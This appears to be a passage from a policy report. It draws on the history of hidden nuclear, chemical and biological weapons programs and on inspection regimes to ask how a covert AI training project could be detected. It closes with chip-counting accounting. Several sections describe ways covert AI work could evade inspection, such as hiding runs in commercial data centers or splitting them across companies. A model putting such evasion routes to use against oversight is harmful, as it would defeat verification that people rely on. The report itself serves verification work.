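Iraq's secret nuclear program came to light only because the country invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programs and gave inspectors far stronger powers than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. A defector described the electromagnets Iraq was using to enrich uranium. That June, inspectors photographed trucks hauling the equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired shots over their heads. In September the inspectors found a store of program documents.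 When they refused to hand the papers back, Iraqi forces held them in a car park for four days.

Inspectors learned more after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that in 1990 it had begun a crash program to build a bomb from the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, which inspectors had been counting. Learning this took more than four years and another defector, even though inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country.

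### The Additional Protocol

The agency responded to Iraq's secret program in 1993 with Programme 93+2, a plan to improve safeguards within two years. It already had the legal right to carry out some of the proposed measures, so inspectors could immediately start wiping surfaces at declared sites and analyzing the dust. Other measures needed new authority from each state, and in 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement for granting it.

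Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol has to declare its uranium mines, fuel research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to see any part of a nuclear site, usually on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also visit other places to follow up a question or inconsistency. These declarations make a secret program harder to hide because a cheating state has to invent a story about its mines, laboratories and factories that agrees with trade records, published research and satellite images.

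South Korea's case shows that the protocol can expose even small activities. The protocol took effect there in February 2004, and by August the government had admitted that scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium without telling the agency. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but routine inspections twenty years earlier would not have covered the work.

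However, states can refuse the protocol because the NPT does not require it. Iran applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and again during the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021.

### The broader conclusion

The Additional Protocol introduced a new kind of finding, the broader conclusion, which covers undeclared as well as declared material. A state can receive this finding only if it has both an Additional Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which applies to all its nuclear material.

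The agency's analysts first list the routes the state could take to one significant quantity of bomb material. One route might start with used fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant and end in a hidden metal workshop. The analysts consider what evidence each step would leave, then compare the state's declarations with inspection results, dust samples, satellite images, trade data and information from other governments. They assess only what the state could technically do, without judging whether it wants a bomb.

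To draw the conclusion, they have to find no indication that

- the state diverted declared material from peaceful use
- anyone produced or processed undeclared material at a declared site
- the state had undeclared material or activities anywhere else

If the IAEA has no remaining concerns about a country, it concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It reached this conclusion for 75 states in its findings for 2024. For 61 other states with a protocol, it could reach a conclusion only about *declared* nuclear material, which covers the material that inspectors have counted but not the whole country.

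The agency has no fixed timetable for drawing a broader conclusion. It drew its first in 1999, for Australia, about two years after that country's protocol took effect. Morocco first received one for 2024, about 13 years after its protocol took effect. A state with many old facilities or gaps in its records may need longer than one with a single research reactor.

The agency has to draw the conclusion again every year, and it publishes the results in its Safeguards Implementation Report, the latest of which covers 2025. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 75 states held the broader conclusion and the agency was still evaluating another 63. So after more than a quarter of a century, a little over half of the states that accepted both agreements had received the strongest assurance the agency offers.

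A country can lose the broader conclusion even if it behaves well. According to the European Union's statement, the agency again could not draw that conclusion for Ukraine, because wartime conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. The agency had found nothing suspicious there, but it was right to withhold the conclusion because it had not been able to check all the material.

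A finding of "no indication" deserves more confidence the more likely the agency was to find an indication if there was one. The agency sets target detection probabilities for thefts from declared stocks, but it publishes no comparable figure for finding a secret plant. A mistaken finding could also weaken later inspections, because states that receive the finding can get lighter inspections at some facilities on the grounds that they have no hidden plant to which they could send stolen material.

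No government or inspector has publicly exposed a weapons program in a state that held the conclusion at the time. This is encouraging, but most of the 75 states drew little suspicion in the first place.

### How seven secret projects were exposed

The table covers the best-known hidden programs since the 1980s. Dates are approximate, because work often started years before there was a building to find. "Outsiders" includes intelligence services, which sometimes knew for years before they told the IAEA.

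| Project | Secret work began | Outsiders knew | What gave it away | Was there still time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Early 1980s | 1991 | Postwar inspections, helped by a defector and intelligence | Yes, but only because a war had already stopped the work |
| North Korea, plutonium | Undeclared separation by about 1989 | 1992 | Samples that contradicted its declaration, then satellite images | Yes. A 1994 deal froze production, then collapsed, and it tested a bomb in 2006 |
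| North Korea, enrichment | 1990s | Suspected by 2002, plant seen in 2010 | Intelligence about purchases, then North Korea's own disclosure | No. It already had bombs |
| Libya | 1980s, with large centrifuge purchases from the late 1990s | By the early 2000s | Spies inside the supplier network and a seized shipment | Yes. Libya gave up the program in 2003 |
| Syria, reactor | About 2001 | 2006 to 2007 | Intelligence, including photographs from inside the building | Yes. Israel bombed it in 2007 before it started up |
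| Iran, Natanz | Enrichment research in 1985, plant around 2000 | 2002 in public, earlier in secret | Intelligence and an exile opposition group | Yes. The plant was not yet running |
| Iran, Fordow | 2006 to 2007 | Before September 2009 | Foreign intelligence, followed by Iran's admission | Yes. The plant was not yet running |

Inspectors' own measurements started the discovery in only one case, North Korea. In 1992 the country told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch in 1990. But plutonium produces another element, americium, at a known rate, so inspectors can tell from the mixture when the plutonium was last purified. Samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex pointed to several batches on different dates. North Korea refused when the agency asked to visit two sites that might hold waste from the separation.

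In the other cases, outsiders needed an informant, a supplier, a spy or some other source of intelligence. Libya bought its centrifuges from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which British and American agents had infiltrated. In October 2003, officials stopped a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya, which was already negotiating with Britain and the United States about giving up its program. The program relied on this one supplier and could not continue once the network was exposed. Libya gave it up that December.

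Syria's builders hid the usual shape of a reactor inside a plain square building, so years of satellite photographs did not give analysts enough reason to call it one. Photographs from inside the building settled the question in 2007. The IAEA first heard about the site after Israel had destroyed it. By the time inspectors visited in 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building, but they still found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

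Large buildings were exposed sooner than research was. Iran's scientists worked on enrichment for about 17 years before the public learned of it, but the plant at Natanz became public about two years after construction began. A search that relies on noticing construction may therefore work well for the last stage of a program but poorly for the years of work before it.

Five of the seven rows give a plain "yes" in the last column, but this is not a success rate, because the table leaves out any program that nobody found. The table would look the same if there had been ten secret programs and three were never discovered, and those three would probably have been the best hidden. For the same reason, the table cannot show that defectors and intelligence are the best ways of finding secret programs in general, only that they are the best ways of finding the kind that have been found.

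Few large secret nuclear programs from the 1980s probably remain unknown today. Successful programs tend to end in a test explosion, and over time governments fall, archives open, and scientists retire and write memoirs. But this evidence takes decades to accumulate, and a covert AI project that succeeded might not leave others the chance to learn about it that way.

The last column can also mislead, because having time to act did not mean that governments used it well. North Korea's plutonium discrepancy came to light 14 years before its first test, but its neighbors and the United States did not prevent the test.

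### A state that wanted to be believed

South Africa built six nuclear weapons during the 1970s and 1980s, then took them apart. It joined the NPT in July 1991. It first declared its enriched uranium without mentioning the bombs, which President F. W. de Klerk revealed to parliament in March 1993. The IAEA then had to confirm that the bombs were gone and that South Africa had not kept any of the uranium.

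Inspectors checked the completeness of South Africa's nuclear declaration under nearly ideal conditions. The government let them visit any site they had a reason to see. They interviewed the people who had run the program and examined the shafts dug in the Kalahari Desert for a nuclear test. Most importantly, they had years of operating records from the enrichment plant. Enriching uranium leaves behind a predictable amount of depleted uranium, so inspectors could use the waste and the records to calculate how much bomb material the plant should have made.

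At first the figures did not fully match. The plant had run badly at times, and its operators had not measured everything as well as an inspector would want. After a long reconstruction, the agency found the declared stock consistent with what the plant could have produced. It could not rule out small errors, and South Africa had destroyed most of the weapon design documents before the inspectors arrived. The agency did not draw its broader conclusion for the country until 2010.

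South Africa had a reason to be open, because it was ending its isolation and gained nothing from leaving other countries in doubt. Inspectors could also check its account against physical records. If either the motive or the records had been missing, they probably could not have determined whether the account was true.

### A program that was no longer there

In 2002, Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons program, but it could not convince the governments that mattered most.

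The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. When they returned in November 2002, nobody had an unbroken record of what had happened to equipment and staff in the meantime. Iraq had also destroyed a lot of equipment and paperwork in 1991, without inspectors present, to hide how much it had owned. Years later it could not document what it had destroyed, and because it had lied before, even its true statements were hard to believe.

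On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his teams had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. They had also concluded that the aluminum tubes that American officials believed were for centrifuges were more likely for rockets, and that documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

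The invasion began less than two weeks later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with full access to prisoners and files. It concluded that Iraq had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

The nuclear inspectors were right, and their evidence was good considering that they had worked for only three and a half months. But it did not persuade officials who were sure that Iraq was cheating and was good at hiding it. Under Bayes' rule, finding nothing should barely change such a person's belief, because they expect inspectors to find nothing whether or not a program exists. Some officials even treated the lack of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its program, so no inspection result could have changed their minds. The war also had other motives, so better inspections might not have prevented it.

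### What inspectors have lost in Iran

In Iran, inspectors who knew a nuclear program well suddenly lost access to it. Before June 2025 they were in the country almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, after years of unanswered questions about undeclared material at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

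The IAEA's detailed record of Iran's enriched uranium became outdated once the country was attacked. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, an IAEA report to its board dated 4 June 2026, puts the stock on the day of the first attack at 9,874.9 kg. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers prefer. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of the more highly enriched uranium directly and estimated the rest.

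At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported a similar figure from Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, who warned that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. He added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

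In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, and inspectors visited several undamaged facilities. Iran ended that agreement in November, after the UN had reimposed sanctions and the board had demanded more information. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. By June the agency had been able to visit only one of the 22 declared facilities in that reporting period, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and it could not give the size, composition or location of the enriched uranium stock.

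Satellite images provided a little of the missing information. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The images could not show whether the people driving there were moving the uranium, guarding it or clearing rubble.

Images are better at showing whether a known site is being rebuilt. Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's nuclear program is peaceful without inspectors*. This is useful evidence against a quick return to large-scale enrichment at the old plants, but it says little about whether Iran has a small plant somewhere else.

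Iran may already have such a plant. It declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan in 2025, and inspectors planned to see it for the first time on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* describes a November 2026 report in which the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material. Iran had stopped following the rule that a state must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

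The agency had also lost track of Iran's centrifuges long before the attacks. Since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests them, so it cannot say how many exist. Having both uranium and centrifuges unaccounted for is much more worrying than having only one of them unaccounted for.

The latest report, dated 13 November 2026, shows little improvement. Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". Inspectors had lost continuity of knowledge over the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier, though they would normally expect to check it about once a month. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the board had already referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

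None of this shows that Iran has moved any uranium toward a bomb. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock remained near Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington research group that specializes in nuclear programs, complained that the June report gave less detail about the location than he had given in interviews. The institute wanted information about other possible storage sites, including Fordow and two tunnel complexes near Natanz. Neither the agency nor its critics can enter any of these places, so both are relying on impressions.

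Readmitting inspectors would not immediately restore what they lost. Iran would have to declare where everything is, and inspectors would have to measure it again, some of it possibly under rubble. If the bombing had made a tenth of the 60 percent uranium impossible to recover or measure, about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity, would be unaccounted for. Iran could report that loss truthfully and still be unable to prove it, much as Iraq was in 2002.

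The conflict between inspection and military security that Coe and Vaynman describe is unusually open in Iran's case. Iran says that it cannot resume normal inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its facilities. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. In November 2026 the US State Department was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran objected that this might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised to protect confidential information, but a state that expects to be attacked also has to worry that even an honest inspector's notes could help the attacker.

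### From uranium to chips

The nuclear record is less reassuring when applied to AI, because chips differ from bomb material in several ways. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and their isotope ratios reveal how they were made. A few particles can expose a nuclear site even after its owners have cleared it, as happened in Syria. Inspectors can't tell a chip that trained a forbidden model last year from one that served an online shop unless somebody kept trustworthy records of what the chips were doing.

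Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a hidden stock of it is suspicious in itself. Companies sell AI chips by the million, and most buyers want them for ordinary business. An undeclared crate of chips would be a violation only if the rules required its owner to declare it. Chips would also have far more legitimate owners than bomb material does, so inspectors would face more innocent mistakes and false alarms.

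Turning low-enriched uranium into bomb parts takes months, which gives inspectors time to notice that it is missing. But an operator can switch a working cluster from permitted to forbidden computing in hours, without moving anything. Inspectors then have the length of the forbidden training run, plus the time the developers need to make dangerous use of the model, to detect the switch.

AI also has no stable significant quantity. The amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that have changed slowly, but the number of chips that could train a dangerous system falls as algorithms improve. Inspectors who set their sampling rate to find clusters of 10,000 chips would need to find much smaller clusters a few years later. The calculation with the 300 containers shows how quickly their work grows when a cheat needs fewer items.

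AI would be easier to inspect than nuclear programs in some ways. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so counting them avoids the measurement error found at reprocessing plants, although inspectors would still need a reliable chain of custody. A large AI cluster also needs far more electricity than a centrifuge hall, which can fit in a tunnel and draw no more power than an ordinary factory. A covert AI project on the scale of today's largest training runs might well be easier to detect than Fordow was, but this advantage shrinks for smaller projects.

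The biggest difference may be political. The United States and China are recognized nuclear powers under the NPT, and their safeguards agreements cover only material or sites that the agency selects from lists the governments provide. Inspectors check that nobody improperly withdraws the selected material, but they do not look for undeclared plants or try to confirm that either country has declared everything. Neither country can receive the broader conclusion. An AI agreement would need that kind of assurance most for these two countries.

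The first worldwide declaration of AI chips would also come late, after thousands of companies had already bought, resold, moved or thrown away equipment it would have to cover. In South Africa, inspectors took years to reconstruct the output of one small enrichment plant, even with its logs, its waste and the government's help. Chips leave nothing like depleted uranium that inspectors could check the declared total against.

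## Secret chemical and biological programs

Chemical and biological weapons are harder to search for than nuclear ones, because ordinary industry uses most of the same materials and equipment. Much of the equipment in a pesticide factory could also make nerve agents, and Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Governments banned both kinds of weapon, but they gave only the chemical ban an inspection system, which is the most extensive of any worldwide disarmament treaty.

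### How inspectors check the chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans its 193 member states from developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Each state must declare any chemical weapons it holds and any plant that has made them, then destroy both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch.

Members also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals a weapon maker could use. The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules:

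| | What it contains | Example | What members may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Weapon agents and their closest ingredients, with almost no other use | Sarin | Hold up to one tonne in total, for research, medicine and protection |
| **Schedule 2** | Chemicals with limited commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Make and use them, but declare plants above set amounts and accept inspections |
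| **Schedule 3** | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | The same, with higher thresholds |

The schedules leave out most of the chemical industry. Members also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons. More than 4,000 of these plants are open to inspection. In a typical year before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW visited 169, an average of one visit per plant roughly every 24 years.

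The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical made or kept as a weapon, including those not on the lists that inspectors use. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and members did not agree to add them to Schedule 1 until 2019. Using them as weapons was already illegal, but inspectors had no listed entry to check for. A cap on the size of AI training runs would have a similar weakness, because inspectors can check the cap but someone may find a dangerous method that stays below it. A general ban on dangerous AI would make that method illegal but would not give inspectors a specific limit to check.

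Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. To protect secrets, that state can cover equipment or limit which rooms inspectors enter, and it can wait up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country before letting them into the site. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

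This is close to what a search for covert AI projects would need, but no member is known to have used it. The United States accused Iran of violating the convention for years without requesting a search, and the Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to set a precedent. A government that requests a search has to reveal some of what its spies know, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that the inspection cleared it. The first request will also look more hostile the longer members go without making one. An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by giving each side a fixed number of visits a year, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

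The OPCW's staff cannot search for a hidden stockpile on their own initiative. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the OPCW's head told members that the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", even after credible reports of chemical weapons use. The International Peace Institute (2017) took the broader view that the director-general has an inherent power to send a fact-finding mission when allegations of use are serious. Even on that reading, the power begins only after an alleged attack.

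### Declared stockpiles and the rest

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. By then, eight countries had destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared agents. Inspectors at the destruction plants counted munitions and sampled what went in. Their checks are excellent evidence that the declared weapons are gone, but several countries had more than they declared.

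Albania found 16 tonnes of mustard agent in bunkers years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its former communist government had left the stock there, and the officials who joined the convention apparently did not know about it. Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004, after it gave up its nuclear program. When Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared several hundred more munitions that he had kept back for seven years, even with inspectors in the country.

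In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later a Novichok agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) again blamed Russia for that poison, which killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, and for a Novichok attack on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both. If Britain is right, Russia either kept a little back or made more, in amounts too small for inspectors counting thousands of tonnes to notice.

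### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention under threat of attack. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from 1,144 to 1,466, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The United States prepared air strikes, then agreed with Russia that President Bashar al-Assad would give up his chemical weapons instead. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships carried them abroad for destruction in 2014. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

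The OPCW set up a team that year to check whether the declaration was complete by comparing it with samples, documents and interviews. By 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times because of what investigators had discovered, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). Each amendment confirmed that the previous version had been wrong, and investigators still could not tell from it whether the new one was complete.

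Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) describes one of these disputes. Inspectors took a sample at Barzah, a research site near Damascus, and laboratories found a chemical that could have come from the breakdown of a Schedule 1 agent. Syria promised to look into it but had still not given an adequate explanation two years later. Sampling could not resolve other gaps. In December 2024, the OPCW (2024) was still worried about weapons Syria had declared but whose fate nobody could verify.

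Attacks gave the clearest sign that Syria had not declared everything. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017, almost three years after the declared chemicals left the country. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the secretariat had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. When Assad fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had raised were still unresolved.

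### What inspectors found after Assad fell

The new government let inspectors in, and they began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, reports that Assad had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. Its teams had visited more than 20 of these and thought that at least four might be places Syria should have declared. If the same share held for all the suspected sites, about 20 would fall into that category. This estimate is rough because inspectors chose sites partly by priority and partly by where they could travel safely.

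At one site, inspectors sampled corroded, buried barrels and found two chemical warfare agents. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location that Syria had already reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In May 2026, a team visiting high-priority sites near the coast and in central Syria found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used at Ghouta in 2013.

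In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used in making nerve agents to its declaration. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014. The bombs were probably empty, since the council's approved plan covered Category 3 weapons, the convention's term for unfilled munitions and related equipment. Empty bombs are good evidence of an undeclared program but weaker evidence of a large hidden stock of nerve agent.

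The search for Syria's chemical weapons is far from over. The OPCW (2026) reported in March that it had begun reassessing the whole program and drawing up a complete inventory. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 24 November that a team had found what was probably more weapons equipment earlier that month, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages of records, but Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* lists land mines, damaged buildings and records that Assad's officials hid or destroyed among the remaining obstacles. Israeli strikes have also forced inspectors to cancel visits. The OPCW lacks a quarter of its annual budget, mainly because the United States has not paid its full share, and The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*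 (2026) reports that the organization planned to pause deployments to Syria in December.

Russia, Assad's ally, accused the OPCW of dragging out the case for more than a decade to look for "so-called concealed elements" of the program. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador said this in September, four months after inspectors had found the bombs.

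The inspectors had been right since 2014 that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but for most of that time they could not find the missing weapons. Knowing that Syria was hiding something also did not prevent the attacks of 2017. It is much easier to notice that an account does not add up than to find what it leaves out. If inspectors found 20,000 AI chips missing from a country's accounts, they too might be sure of a violation without knowing where to look.

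### The Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but no inspectorate checks whether they comply. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. Negotiators worked on an inspection system until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. He adds that biotechnology's overlap with ordinary industry made those disputes worse.

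The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors, but it began a large expansion of its weapons program at about the time it signed. Much of the new work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and medicines, as some of them did. At its height in the 1980s, the whole program employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites, though this estimate depends heavily on former workers' recollections. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax agent in wartime. Such plants were mostly on standby in peacetime, so there was no large stockpile for a spy to find.

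The program came closest to exposure in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Reports reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. This was believable because anthrax occurs in livestock in the region and people can catch it from meat.

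American intelligence analysts suspected a leak, but outside scientists disagreed for over a decade. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present the tainted-meat explanation, and several American experts, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. Evidence that could have settled the matter was in Sverdlovsk, where the KGB had seized hospital records but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the spores.

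Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region's Communist Party in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The team published this in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak and three years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Even if outsiders had established the cause at once, they would have learned only that one military site handled anthrax, which defensive research might also require.

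Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological program only when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a program far larger than those governments had imagined. For several years, the United States had been accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, so analysts were right that a program existed, but they had missed the role of the civilian institutes for about 16 years.

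The United States also raised at least one alarm that was probably false. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying a poison known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others found that the samples consisted largely of bee droppings. After that, accurate accusations were easier to dismiss as propaganda.

British and American experts, guided by Pasechnik's information, visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, and their hosts kept them out of some areas and denied everything. The visitors left convinced that the Soviets had a weapons program, but their evidence would not have persuaded a skeptic. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had helped prepare the cover stories. He had believed that the Americans were also running a secret program until he toured their former weapons sites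 that December and found none. He emigrated to the United States in 1992 and gave a senior insider's account of the Soviet program, although other specialists doubt some of his claims about particular weapons.

Russia agreed to further visits in 1992, but these stopped within a few years. Foreign inspectors have never entered its main military biological laboratories, so nobody outside Russia can confirm that the program ended.

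### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and decided to help start it. The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, more in Russia, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of its members were trained chemists, doctors and engineers.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons before chemical ones. Between 1990 and 1993, members sprayed what they believed were botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Their anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. In the summer of 1993, neighbors of the sect's Tokyo building complained about a foul-smelling mist. Officials took a sample of the liquid, but scientists didn't identify the anthrax in it until years later.

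The sect had more success with sarin. It used front companies to buy chemicals and laboratory equipment. It also bought a helicopter from Russia and a sheep station in Western Australia, where members tested the nerve agent on sheep. It built a plant near Mount Fuji to make tonnes of sarin and hid it behind a false shrine. The plant leaked and never worked properly, and members made smaller batches in a laboratory.

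Police had a long series of warnings:

- In November 1989 a lawyer who was acting against the sect disappeared with his wife and baby son, and one of the sect's badges turned up in their home.
- In June 1994 sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against the sect. Police suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home.
- In July 1994 villagers near the sarin plant complained of fumes.
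- In November 1994 a police laboratory found traces of sarin's breakdown products in soil from beside the plant.

A newspaper reported the soil result on 1 January 1995, and the sect hurriedly destroyed most of its sarin and disguised the plant. Police planned a raid for 22 March. Two days earlier, members released a new, impure batch on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack sent thousands of people to hospital and eventually killed 14.

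The police detected the project at least four months before the attack but took too long to stop it. In the earlier inequality, *F(s)* was short enough but *R* was too long. Separate regional forces held different pieces of evidence, officers were wary of raiding a legally recognized religion, and making sarin was not yet a specific crime in Japan. An AI search could fail in the same way if inspectors had to argue about jurisdiction after finding a good lead.

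Aum's failures also suggest that money and science degrees are not enough to make these weapons well. This is somewhat reassuring, although the evidence comes from a single group. It may not apply well to AI, because software can be copied perfectly, so a sect that stole a finished model would not have to learn how to make one.

### Whether AI is more like biology

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same difficult category as biological weapons, and these cases show what that could mean in practice. Biopreparat did its weapons work in real pharmaceutical institutes, much as a company could run a forbidden training job in a data center that also serves customers. Visitors to the institutes could not prove what the equipment was for. AI companies, like drug companies, have valuable secrets to protect. A few people can know the purpose of a project while everyone else maintains the machines. Someone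 who steals one copy of a finished AI model can make more, just as someone who steals a sample of bacteria can grow more.

AI development near the frontier is arguably harder to hide than a biological weapons program because it still needs a large, power-hungry cluster with chips from a few suppliers. A biological laboratory fits in an ordinary building and can buy its equipment from many suppliers. Satellites could photograph Soviet institutes for years without revealing what went on inside. But if owners had to declare every large AI cluster, finding an undeclared one would show a violation, even if searchers didn't know what it was used for.

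Commercial secrets may be a smaller obstacle than the biological case suggests. American chemical companies helped to design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and tried them out at their own plants before the treaty took effect. The drug industry resisted similar inspections for biology. AI companies could support inspections or resist them, and would probably be more cooperative if they helped write the rules.

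Nuclear weapons are the better comparison for training an AI model, as long as training takes thousands of chips, while biological weapons are the better comparison for the finished model. As algorithms improve and training needs fewer chips, training also becomes more like the biological case. Daley distinguishes a hidden cluster of chips, which searchers have to detect, from a training run split among several companies or countries. Each part of a split run may be visible, but it is difficult to add the parts up and decide who is responsible. Counting chips could help with both problems, provided the count starts before the chips have scattered.

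## Counting chips from the factory onward

Searchers can look for a covert project by counting AI chips. They estimate how many chips the factories have made, verify the location of as many as they can, and treat the rest as missing. In symbols,

*U = P − V − S*

Here *P* is the number of chips ever made, *V* is the number that inspectors have verified at known places, *S* is the number that owners can prove they scrapped, and *U* is the number unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of balance for a single plant, but this one covers the whole world.

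*U* would include any hidden cluster, but also chips that broke and were thrown away, chips in forgotten storerooms, and chips whose serial numbers were mistyped. Any error in *P* also changes *U* by the same amount. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Epoch AI puts the total output of the leading chip designers at about 20 million H100-equivalents. A 2 percent error in that figure would be 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large covert project.

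### From wafers to finished chips

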